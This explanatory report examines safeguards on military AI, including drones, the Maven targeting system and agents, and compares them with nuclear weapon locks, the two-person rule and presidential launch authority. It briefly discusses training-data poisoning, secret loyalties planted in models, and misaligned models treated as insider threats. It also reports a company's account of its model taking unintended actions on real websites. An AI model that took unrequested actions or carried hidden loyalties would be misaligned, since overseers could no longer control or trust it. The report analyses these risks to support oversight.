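# Safeguards on military AI beyond computer security: technical controls, institutions and constitutional checks

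## What are military AI systems, and what kinds of safeguard apply to them?

A military AI system is software using machine learning that a military uses in weapons, targeting, planning, intelligence or command. Machine learning software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Armed forces have used AI for decades. The US military, for example, developed a tool for planning the transport of troops and supplies in the late 1980s. But AI became a strategic priority only around 2017, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. In 2017 the US Department of Defense (also styled the Department of War since September 2025) founded Project Maven to apply machine learning to its surveillance data. The paper puts world military spending on AI at $9.2 billion in 2023, double the 2022 figure.

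Militaries protect this software with computer security, which keeps unauthorised people out. Computer security does not stop someone with valid access from giving an unlawful order, or the software from going wrong by itself. Those problems need other safeguards, and the right ones depend partly on the kind of system.

### Three kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. One recent example is a version of the Molniya, a small winged Russian attack drone. On July 6, 2026, one crashed into a wall near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that these were the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from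 a drone with an experimental AI targeting system. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage believe that the operators enter an approximate target, such as a gas station, and that on arrival the AI takes over, recognises objects such as propane tanks and steers towards them with no pilot, according to Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, a Norwegian summary of the same investigation. The drone therefore meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, but only for the last stretch of its flight, when it selects an object to hit in the area a person chose.

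Accounts differ on how many such drones are flying. Three days before the strike, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) cited a Ukrainian expert known as "Flash", who said that Russia had begun using the autonomous Molniya in large numbers around the city. His account is hard to reconcile with the word "experimental". In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, the weapons specialist McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that both armies had deployed drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves in. She thought that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be on it within a few years.

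A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. The software company Palantir builds the leading example, the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the system gathers satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on a single map. One US command fed it from 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box, and an analyst checks the label. The software then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike, comparing distance, fuel and time, and a user orders the strike from the same screen. The system now also includes language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can look for patterns across thousands of detections or suggest courses of action.

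The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, officials told Harper (2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). One of them credited it with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Department of Defense's AI chief said Maven had replaced as many as ten other systems that the military used to analyse data (quoted in Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The officials' figures don't show how many of the recommended targets were correct.

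The newest military AI systems are general-purpose models, large language models that can turn to almost any task with text, images or code. A military can use one as an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps and operates other software instead of only answering questions. US Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, has been building such agents since April 2026. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that the agents train in a sandbox (an isolated copy of a network where mistakes do no damage). The command then lets them into the Army's real network step by step, while human operators check their work and retrain them between tasks. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that none of the agents had yet strayed, though no outside body has confirmed this. He also said that the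 command means to loosen their limits over time.

Other agent projects are closer to combat. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, a project for battle management, decision support and targeting (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). Days later, Tucker noted continuing concern about who governs such software (Tucker 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

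Ordinary staff mostly have chatbots. The department's own platform, GenAI.mil, drew more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). One official complained that building agents on it was impossible (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), although the department's trainers had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July. Commercial models also run on classified networks, and the department has been replacing those supplied by Anthropic after a dispute over limits on their use. In late 2026, then, military networks have only a few agents, most of them with narrow tasks.

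### What computer security protects

Security engineers try to protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read its information. In a military AI system, this includes target lists, intelligence and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Integrity means that nobody can alter the software or its data without permission, for example by planting false coordinates. Availability means that the system works when its users need it, even if an enemy is jamming the radio link or flooding the network with traffic.

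AI agents give attackers a new target, the agents themselves. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an Army official who raised this concern: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

Confidentiality, integrity and availability all concern unauthorised people, and none of them covers the content of an order. If a general with a valid login directs a strike on a hospital, the system can still have all three properties.

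### Four failures

Things can go wrong with a military AI system in at least four ways, and it helps to sort them by who or what is at fault.

- Theft or tampering by an outsider: someone with no right of access steals the system, alters it or takes it over.
- Abuse by an insider: someone with valid access, such as an operator, technician or contractor, uses it for a purpose outside their authority.
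- Misuse by an authorised commander: a person whose orders the system accepts by design gives an unlawful one.
- Misbehaviour by the system itself: the software does something that nobody ordered, whether through a plain error or because its training gave it aims or habits that its makers did not intend.

An insider and an authorised commander both have working passwords, but their unit responds to them differently. A technician who redirects a drone is breaking the unit's rules, so the unit has every reason to intervene. A commander who gives an unlawful order has the unit's support, at least at first, because the unit's job is to obey its commander.

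It is not always clear whether a military AI system malfunctioned or did what its operators intended. The Zaporizhzhia drone may have been following its operators' intentions when it flew at a gas station. In that case, any unlawfulness lies with whoever chose the target, and calling the deaths a malfunction would excuse that person. Or the AI may have misjudged its final approach, since the drone hit a wall. Wreckage alone can show that a drone carried a computer able to select targets, but it is much weaker evidence of what the operators intended.

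### Four kinds of safeguard

Computer security protects a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorised people. Technical controls on use also constrain authorised users. Access control limits each user to certain actions, and multi-party authorisation requires several people to approve an action. Engineers can build such a rule into a tamper-resistant chip, so that it does not depend on anyone's promise to follow it. They can also try to train the model to refuse unlawful instructions.

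Institutional controls are checks that rely on an organisation's rules and people, such as reviews before a weapon enters service, inspectors, suppliers' contracts, and lawyers who report to someone other than the commander. They include the US military's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, and the five ethical principles for AI that the Department of Defense adopted in 2020. The Belfer Center explains that under one of these principles, "governability", there should be a way to deactivate a system.

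Constitutional checks are limits that a legislature, a court or the electorate can impose on those who command armed force. A legislature can refuse money or legal authority. A court can declare an order unlawful or punish the person who gave it. Voters can remove a government.

One useful way to judge a safeguard is by who can remove or change it. A defence minister can rewrite a directive, and a commander may be able to order a technician to change a setting, but neither can lawfully dismiss a court.

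Mistakes by civilian AI are often corrected without a specially designed safeguard. Judges notice legal citations that chatbots invent, for example, and job applicants sue over discriminatory hiring software. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, argues that these pressures are weak or reversed in war, because rivalry rewards whoever adopts a system first, civilians on the battlefield bear the worst of the errors, and secrecy hides the evidence. His main example is Israel's use in Gaza of the AI tools Lavender and Habsora, which helped to raise the number of targets the army identified from 50 a year to 100 a day. Sullivan, who teaches law at the US military academy at West Point, writes that outsiders cannot determine how accurate the tools were. He adds that even if every target was lawful, the law weighs expected civilian harm for each strike and not in total, so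 a machine that finds many more lawful targets can greatly increase civilian deaths without any single strike breaking the rule.

Given these incentives, nobody should expect errors in military AI to come to light by themselves, though the argument does not prove that any particular system performs badly. Officials may also be disclosing less. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that, after President Trump had the Defense Department's AI office renamed the Super Intelligence Office, experts urged it to resume publishing the kind of information its predecessor supplied.

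### Example: a drone unit under one headquarters

The United States plans to bring its military's scattered drone efforts under a single headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command. Under a memo of November 30, 2026, the command is to begin operating on October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). One unit in such a command might have several hundred armed drones, an AI model that compares camera images with a list of permitted targets, and a general whose orders the software accepts.

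A foreign intelligence service breaks into the unit's network and slips an altered model into the next software update, so that the drones no longer recognise that country's vehicles. Computer security could stop this. If each drone checks a cryptographic signature before it installs an update, it will reject the altered file. Testing a few drones after every update gives the unit a second chance to catch the altered model.

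A technician in the same unit adds a personal enemy's address to the target list. The login is valid, so computer security lets the change through. A technical control could stop it by blocking technicians' access to target lists or requiring two people to approve each entry. An institutional control, such as an inspector from outside the unit who reads the logs, might deter the technician or catch the change before a drone flies.

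Now suppose the general orders the drones to fire on demonstrators outside the parliament. The login is valid again, and the two-person rule is no obstacle if the second person is the general's deputy. Computer security does harm here because it protects the link that carries the order. A technical control can help only if the general cannot override it, for instance if someone outside the chain of command holds a code that the drones need. Institutional controls can help if a lawyer or officer with the power to block the strike does not depend on the general for promotion. Constitutional checks are the strongest in principle, but they work mainly before and after the event, since no court will sit in the minutes between the order and the first shot.

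The single headquarters matters most for this failure because an unlawful order to use all the drones would have to pass through only one commander, instead of several who may each refuse while the drones are split among the services. Congress has a say in the American case, because a new command of this rank needs authorisation by law. But the two officials in charge of the project wrote in the memo that, without legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

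Finally, suppose that nobody in the unit means any harm, there is no intruder, and every order is lawful. The drones all run the same model, which was trained on summer images. In the first snow it mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, so every drone makes the same error at once. A technical control, such as a limit on where the drones may fire or a working off switch, could stop this, together with an institutional rule that the unit must test the model in winter conditions before using it in them.

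### Two meanings of "verification"

That winter test is an example of behavioural testing, one of two different things people call verification. Behavioural testing means checking before and during use that a system acts as specified. The military that owns the system does it, or hires someone to, with full access to the software. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that rigorous testing and evaluation was one stated benefit of the Department of Defense's decision in March 2026 to make Maven a formal long-term programme.

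Treaty verification means checking that another state keeps an agreement, so the inspector is a foreigner to whom the owner wants to reveal as little as possible. In the drone unit, an engineer can test the model by flying it through thousands of simulated snowfields and counting the tractors it hits. A foreign inspector would need to establish that the drones are running the software their owner declared, and that they will still be running it after the inspectors leave. The engineer's test can't establish either. Such an inspector would also have little to verify yet, since the Belfer Center finds no global agreement on military uses of AI, only overlapping, non-binding frameworks.

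## Is ordinary computer security enough?

Every other safeguard on a military AI system depends on computer security, because an intruder who can alter the system can remove those safeguards. An off switch is no help if someone has rewritten the software that responds to it. Theft is just as serious. The US research organisation RAND points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief who has a model's weights can run it with no restrictions and no monitoring. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which is most of the total. Training the language model GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less for every 750 words.

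### RAND's five security levels

RAND wanted to give companies and governments a common scale for how well a company protects its models. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. They listed the measures a company would need against each class. These lists are the security levels, SL1 to SL5, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

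SL3 should stop criminal gangs and hostile employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers, who can run more than 100 of these a year. SL5 is for the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority, and RAND claims only that such a system could "plausibly" stop most of them. SL3 calls for two independent layers of defence, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At SL5, the stored weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world.

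RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The levels rest on expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

SL5 now has a draft standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They plan against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the weights in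 isolated enclaves, physically caps how much data can leave, and requires two people to authorise critical operations. The draft starts with things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. It also lists unsolved problems, including that private companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough without the government and that current AI chips lack some of the protections the design needs.

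AI companies are still well short of this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading ones at roughly SL3, although a few of their measures come closer to SL4. According to the essay, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview in April 2026. The essay also cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months. If attackers can use those capabilities, a defence that is adequate this year may not be next year. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, calls for a national effort to close the gap.

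Like the weights, the know-how behind AI models is worth stealing, and an employee could give some of it away in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds a parallel five-level scale for this know-how.

The 2024 scale fits some military AI systems better than others. RAND assumed very large models that customers reach over the internet. A general-purpose model on a classified network is also large, and its isolation makes it easier to defend. But a drone's recognition model is small enough to be carried on board, so the enemy may get a copy whenever a drone comes down in enemy-held territory, however well the army guards its data centres. The scale also covers only the theft of weights. RAND expressly excluded the integrity and availability of models and their misuse through legitimate interfaces, so a company could reach SL5 without doing anything about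 unlawful orders.

### Tampering before delivery

An attacker can compromise an AI system before it is finished. Data poisoning means planting misleading examples in a model's training data so that the model learns a flaw. A military model might learn to overlook one type of vehicle, for example. Supply-chain tampering is a broader problem, because there may already be a flaw in anything an army gets from outside, such as a chip, a piece of software or a ready-made model.

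Cryptographic signatures can protect a drone unit's updates from an intruder, but they don't protect against poisoning. A signature proves that a file is the one its maker signed, and here the maker has signed a model without knowing it is flawed. Thiergart and colleagues write that reliably detecting planted content in training data is still an open research problem, and that the best available measures are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Their draft requires companies to hold outside data in a separate area until both software and people have checked it.

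AI agents add to the problem because users extend them with ready-made add-ons. In February 2026 the security firm Koi.ai examined about 10,700 add-ons in a public marketplace and found that 824 were unauthorised or harmful, according to a public comment by the Washington think tank FDD (2026). A military network ought to be far more selective, but the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that standard controls are hard to apply because commercial models are not kept separate from those in military use. An army that adapts a commercial model inherits whatever was in its training data, which the supplier may not disclose.

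### What US law requires

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the yearly law in which Congress sets US defence policy, requires the Department of Defense to create a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, including their weights, source code and training data. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. The department must then impose the framework's rules on companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. The strictest rules must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers used for work such as intelligence and the command of forces.

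Section 1512 of the same law requires a security policy for all AI used in the department, and section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

Section 1513 has a weak timetable. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that it set a deadline for a progress report, June 16, 2026, but none for the framework or the rules. The section also requires the department to build where it can on existing schemes, including CMMC, its programme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. In July 2026 the department suspended the phase of CMMC that would have introduced outside assessors. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper,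 2026) reports that contractors will meanwhile assess themselves, with some government checks. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, defended the pause by saying that "compliance doesn't equal security." She has a point, since a certificate describes a contractor's defences on one day, but without outside assessors the department will know less about both contractors' compliance and their security.

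The department must also weigh each rule's security benefits against how much the rule would slow AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suspect that the department will favor speed. They cite a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

Section 1513 sets stricter rules for AI that would do more harm if someone stole it or tampered with it. Even if the department implements the section in full, a contractor could meet every requirement and still deliver a system that obeys an unlawful order.

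### Why security cannot judge a valid order

The argument that security is not enough has five steps.

1. A security mechanism enforces a policy, which is a set of rules on which users may do which things to which data or equipment.
2. To apply the rules, the mechanism relies on facts that it can check, such as the user's identity, the type of action and the location of the target.
3. Whether a strike is lawful often depends on other facts, such as who is inside a building and how much harm to civilians the commander expects.
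4. A lawful order and an unlawful one can therefore look identical to the mechanism, which must then allow both or block both.
5. An army that blocked both would have a weapon it could not use. So the policy allows both, and the unlawful order goes through.

Let *x* stand for everything the mechanism can check about an order. Its decision is a function *d*(*x*), so two orders with the same *x* always get the same decision. Suppose enemy officers are using a house as a headquarters on Monday, and a general orders drones to strike it. By Tuesday the officers have left and families are sheltering in the house. The general knows this but repeats the order. The login, weapon and coordinates are all the same as on Monday, so if the policy allowed the first strike, it also allows the second.

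Security can still stop some unlawful orders if engineers add to what the mechanism checks. With a map of protected sites, for example, software can block a strike on a known hospital whatever the rank of the person who orders it. This works for unlawful orders that someone foresaw and could describe in terms a computer can check, provided that the general cannot edit the map. It would not protect the families in the house, because they are not on any map of protected sites.

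The argument applies to AI systems as well as to generals. An agent acts with whatever access its users give it, so its harmful actions can look just like its useful ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that the company's model Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, though with minimal real-world impact.

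Security specialists have noticed the problem. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank what the field should do next. It ranked better permission rules for AI agents, which would let an organisation decide in detail what each agent may access, third in importance. The experts also rated it highly cost-effective to study how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, as it discloses, so they have an interest in the field's growth. Thiergart and colleagues also class misaligned models, those with aims their makers did not intend, as a form of insider threat. Many of their defences against spies would also hinder such a model, but their draft does not yet include measures designed specifically for it.

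Tighter permissions can't solve all of this, because a system can also do harm using only the access it should have, as when a targeting model mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles. The AI Now Institute argues that nobody has shown military AI to be fit for use, and that fitness has to be shown for a particular use under particular conditions, since testing a model in the abstract proves little. It sees the lack of evidence as a strong reason for a moratorium on military AI. Its main examples are the Israeli tools Lavender and Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew). The secrecy around such tools is a good reason to demand evidence, though it doesn't prove them unfit.

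### Does good security already cover insiders?

Security engineers can fairly reply that their field has always dealt with insiders too. A bank's software does not let the clerk who enters a large payment also approve it. A well-run network gives each user only the access their job requires, records what they do, and raises an alarm when someone behaves oddly. RAND's SL3 covers hostile employees, and section 1513 names insider threats. On this view, if a technician can add a personal enemy to a drone unit's target list, the unit's problem is bad security.

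Outsiders can also be hard to tell from insiders. Mieke Eoyang, a former Department of Defense official for cyber policy, writes in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* that Chinese hackers have used the stolen credentials of legitimate users, so a defence that works only on strangers would miss them. She wants military AI to detect signs of misuse by authorised users as well, but adds that the right answer often lies in policy or behaviour rather than technology.

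Three classic works of computer security help show how much the engineers' reply covers. The earliest dates from 1973, when the US Air Force wanted a single computer to serve people with different security clearances. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a mathematical model of how such a computer could protect secret information. In their model, every user and file has a level, such as secret or top secret. Users may read only files at or below their own level, and while reading a file, they may write only to files at the same level as that file or higher.

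The rule on writing exists because a trustworthy officer may unknowingly run an untrustworthy program. The program can read whatever the officer can read, but it cannot copy a secret into a less secret file. The rule restrains software that misuses valid access, even if nobody knows what the software is for, and it works as well for AI agents as it did for the programs of the 1970s. An agent that had read a secret target list could not paste it into an unclassified email.

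But the model protects only secrecy. It would let the same agent write false coordinates into a top-secret strike plan, because writing to a higher classification level reveals no secrets. It would also let a general order an unlawful strike, as long as the order had the right classification.

Bell and LaPadula proved that a system stays secure if it starts out secure and every change follows the rules. In the 1980s John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory showed that a system can meet their definition of security and still protect nothing. His hypothetical system responds to any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest security level and then granting access. Anyone who can change the security levels can defeat the model, so the proof is useful only if the right people control those levels.

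In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson shifted the focus from secrecy to integrity, arguing that businesses worry mainly about fraud and error. They described two rules that accountants had long used against both. Users may change important records only through approved procedures, and no single person may carry out every step of a transaction. The employee who orders goods, for instance, should not also confirm their arrival and approve the payment. In Clark and Wilson's scheme, the computer keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and people who certify a procedure may not run it themselves. They recognised that a computer usually cannot check its records against the outside world, but dividing the work among several people makes a false record harder to create.

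In a military version, one analyst might propose a target, another confirm it, and a separate officer give the order. This kind of multi-party authorisation would stop the technician's false entry. So the engineers are largely right about insiders, whose abuses have had a well-known remedy for decades.

These controls work less well against commanders. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that their method fails if the people involved collude. Employees of a company would have to conspire to do this, but a general can order a subordinate to confirm the target. Software can ensure that the order reaches the subordinate, who then has to judge it, but it cannot make that person independent of the general.

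Both models assume that the software enforcing the rules can be trusted. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, questioned this in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler, a program that translates readable code into machine instructions, with a hidden function that appeared nowhere in its own readable code, so checking every line would not reveal it. Thompson concluded that people who use software they did not write have to trust its builders.

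Ordinary software now has a partial defence against compilers that secretly insert malicious code. In the 2000s David Wheeler showed that one can expose such a compiler by recompiling its source code with a second, independent compiler and comparing the results. A trained AI model is harder to check this way, because it has no readable source code and two training runs on the same data usually produce different weights. Access control doesn't solve the problem either, because a builder authorised to work on the model could give it a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, without breaking any access rule.

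### How much is only a matter of definition?

Some of the disagreement is about the word "security". Divided duties, activity logs and narrow permissions for AI agents count as security if the word means enforcing any rule on who may do what, but not if it only means keeping out people who have no right of access. The drone unit needs the same measures under either definition. Most protections against insiders, and many against AI systems that misbehave, are like this: whether they count as security depends on the definition. An isolated network or a limit on what an agent may write reduces the damage whatever caused the misbehaviour.

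Other problems remain under either definition. Security mechanisms enforce a policy, but they cannot establish whether the policy is good or whether the wrong person has the power to change it. They also cannot establish whether an order is lawful when that depends on facts no rule anticipated, whether a model does its permitted job well, or whether its builder deserves trust. Security engineering can support other safeguards, for instance by protecting the activity logs that an inspector reads or proving that the drones carry the same model that the engineers tested, but it does not provide the inspection or the testing.

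Ordinary computer security falls furthest short when the commander who gives the orders also controls the policy. More of it won't restrain that commander unless it gives someone else some of the control.

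## How are nuclear weapons kept from unauthorised use, and does the method carry over to AI?

Nuclear forces have long had controls that split power over a weapon between the unit that holds it and someone else. Designers of these controls face the always/never problem: a nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never work otherwise, whether through accident, theft or disobedience. The weapons must be reliable because an enemy who expected them to fail would have less reason to fear them.

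Each extra lock on a nuclear weapon makes unauthorised use less likely, but it also adds a part that could jam or a code that might not arrive when a real order is given. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted early locks for this reason. They argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they thought readiness mattered more.

### Locks on the weapons

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. According to one account, American inspectors found a German aircraft on a runway with live nuclear weapons on board and a German pilot in the cockpit. The only American control over the aircraft was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the visit, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

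President Kennedy wondered whether control of these weapons "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. He stopped sending weapons to the allies until his officials had plans to fit permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a released code. On June 6, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), or NSAM 160, he ordered locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four aims that a lock could serve, from the easiest to the hardest:

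1. stopping a single mentally disturbed person
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of US control
3. preventing American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority during high tension or combat
4. making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner expected the locks then available to stop a disturbed individual and to deter troops. He thought a captured weapon could be fully protected only if it destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Engineers later buried the locks deep inside the weapons. On newer models, entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables the weapon until a factory rebuilds it. The change took decades, and in 1981 about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks.

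According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), the locks on US nuclear weapons were meant to stop unauthorised use by enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured US troops and America's own allies. Concern about the allies was the original reason for the locks.

A lock's effectiveness depends on who has the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it. If circumstances demanded, headquarters could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would then have the same control as before the lock was fitted.

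### Checks on people

The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone goes near a nuclear weapon or its controls, so that each can watch the other. It also applies to launches. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the US land-based missiles, a code first enables a missile, and a crew of two must then give a "launch vote" to fire it. The rule stops a lone insider, but it fails if the two people conspire or if one of them isn't paying attention.

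Personnel reliability screening makes unauthorised use less likely. Before people work with US nuclear weapons, the military checks their medical and psychological history, alcohol and drug use, and conduct. Supervisors continue to monitor them afterwards and can suspend anyone who seems unfit. This removes some people who are unstable or easy to blackmail. Screening is much less effective against a stable person who hides their intentions, and it relies on colleagues to report what they see.

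### Devices against accidents

Other devices protect against accidents. In 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the accident defeated all but one of the safety mechanisms on one of the bombs.

An environmental sensing device keeps a weapon from arming until it detects the conditions of real use. For a missile warhead, these are strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration as it re-enters the atmosphere. A warhead that falls off a truck would not meet these conditions. The device also hinders a thief who has taken the warhead without its missile.

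Strong links are switches that keep electricity away from the detonators. Each closes only on a particular signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A modern US weapon has two, one that responds to a deliberate input from the crew and one that responds to the right flight path. Engineers estimate that each has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an accident. If *A* and *B* are the failures of the two links, the chance of both is

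P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*).

If the two strong links fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is the US design standard for an accident. If whatever breaks one link also breaks the other, the second adds no protection. A fire could break both, so weapons also have weak links, which are parts they cannot detonate without. One example is a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature, so that the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the heat could damage the strong links.

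### The code that may have been all zeros

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the US land-based Minuteman missile, claimed that until 1977 the eight-digit code for enabling the missiles was 00000000, and that every crew knew it. When Congress asked about this, the Air Force replied that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used" to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

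Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. According to a 1973 manual, crews were to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". That could have been just a resting position, like zeros on a suitcase lock, but Blair adds that the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. He also quotes an official history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, on a 1977 programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres so that crews would have to receive it with the launch order.

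The history is the better evidence because it shows that the crews already had the code, whatever its digits were, so the lock could not stop the people it was meant to restrain. The change was made because the command wanted to save money by using fewer crews and to let one member sleep during a shift, which required a technical substitute for the two-person rule. Blair writes that crews had already been sleeping on duty and that the Air Force had ignored it.

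Blair's story about the Minuteman code does not show that permissive action links failed. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confused these links with "use control systems". The Minuteman code controlled the missile's launch, while a permissive action link controls the arming of the weapon itself.

### Assertive and delegative control

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished two ways for civilian leaders to control nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, they keep the means of using the weapons out of the military's hands, for example by withholding codes. This helps prevent unauthorised use, but an enemy who kills the leaders or cuts their communications may prevent any response. Under delegative control, leaders give the military those means and trust it to obey. This helps ensure that the weapons can be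 used when needed, but it relies on more people's judgement.

The United States has used both assertive and delegative control. It put locks on its nuclear weapons in Europe, but for decades its missile submarines had no lock that needed a code from outside. A submarine is hard to reach by radio and hard for terrorists or allies to seize, so the Navy relied on procedures that involve several keys and much of the crew. It added a coded control to the submarines in the late 1990s. Control of the Minuteman force before 1977 appeared assertive but, if Blair is right, was delegative in practice.

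War also pushes leaders to delegate control of nuclear weapons. A War on the Rocks article points out that US safeguards concentrate on the time before the president authorises nuclear use. But the danger of unauthorised launches grows after a first limited strike, just when leaders most need to control escalation. The article concludes that no command system can combine tight control with the flexibility needed in war, so the United States should rely less on limited nuclear strikes.

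### The person the locks do not stop

None of these controls restrains the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) explains that the president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike. He does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. He carries a card with codes, but these only prove his identity. Once the Pentagon has confirmed it, US Strategic Command carries out the order, and nothing in the hardware checks whether the order is lawful.

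The arrangement dates from the Cold War. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in half that time, so some analysts think a president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness". But the same procedure applies when the United States would use nuclear weapons first and the president might have days to deliberate.

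Any check on the president therefore has to come from institutions. US officers must obey only lawful orders, and the laws of war apply to nuclear strikes. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley told Congress that he was not in the chain of command for a launch, but that he would take part in a conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

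Experts disagree about the source of the US president's authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* attributes it largely to policy tradition, which officials first wrote down in 1948. If the authority rests mostly on policy, Congress has more room to change it.

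Some members of Congress have proposed laws against using nuclear weapons first without congressional approval, and the fiscal 2027 defence bill also has a nuclear-launch clause. Supporters of these limits accept that nobody could consult Congress during an incoming attack, but argue that there would be time in less extreme cases. Defenders of the present system reply that a president can already choose to wait, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Their reply answers the worry about haste, but not the worry that a president who has had plenty of time might still give an unlawful order.

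### Where the analogy with AI fails

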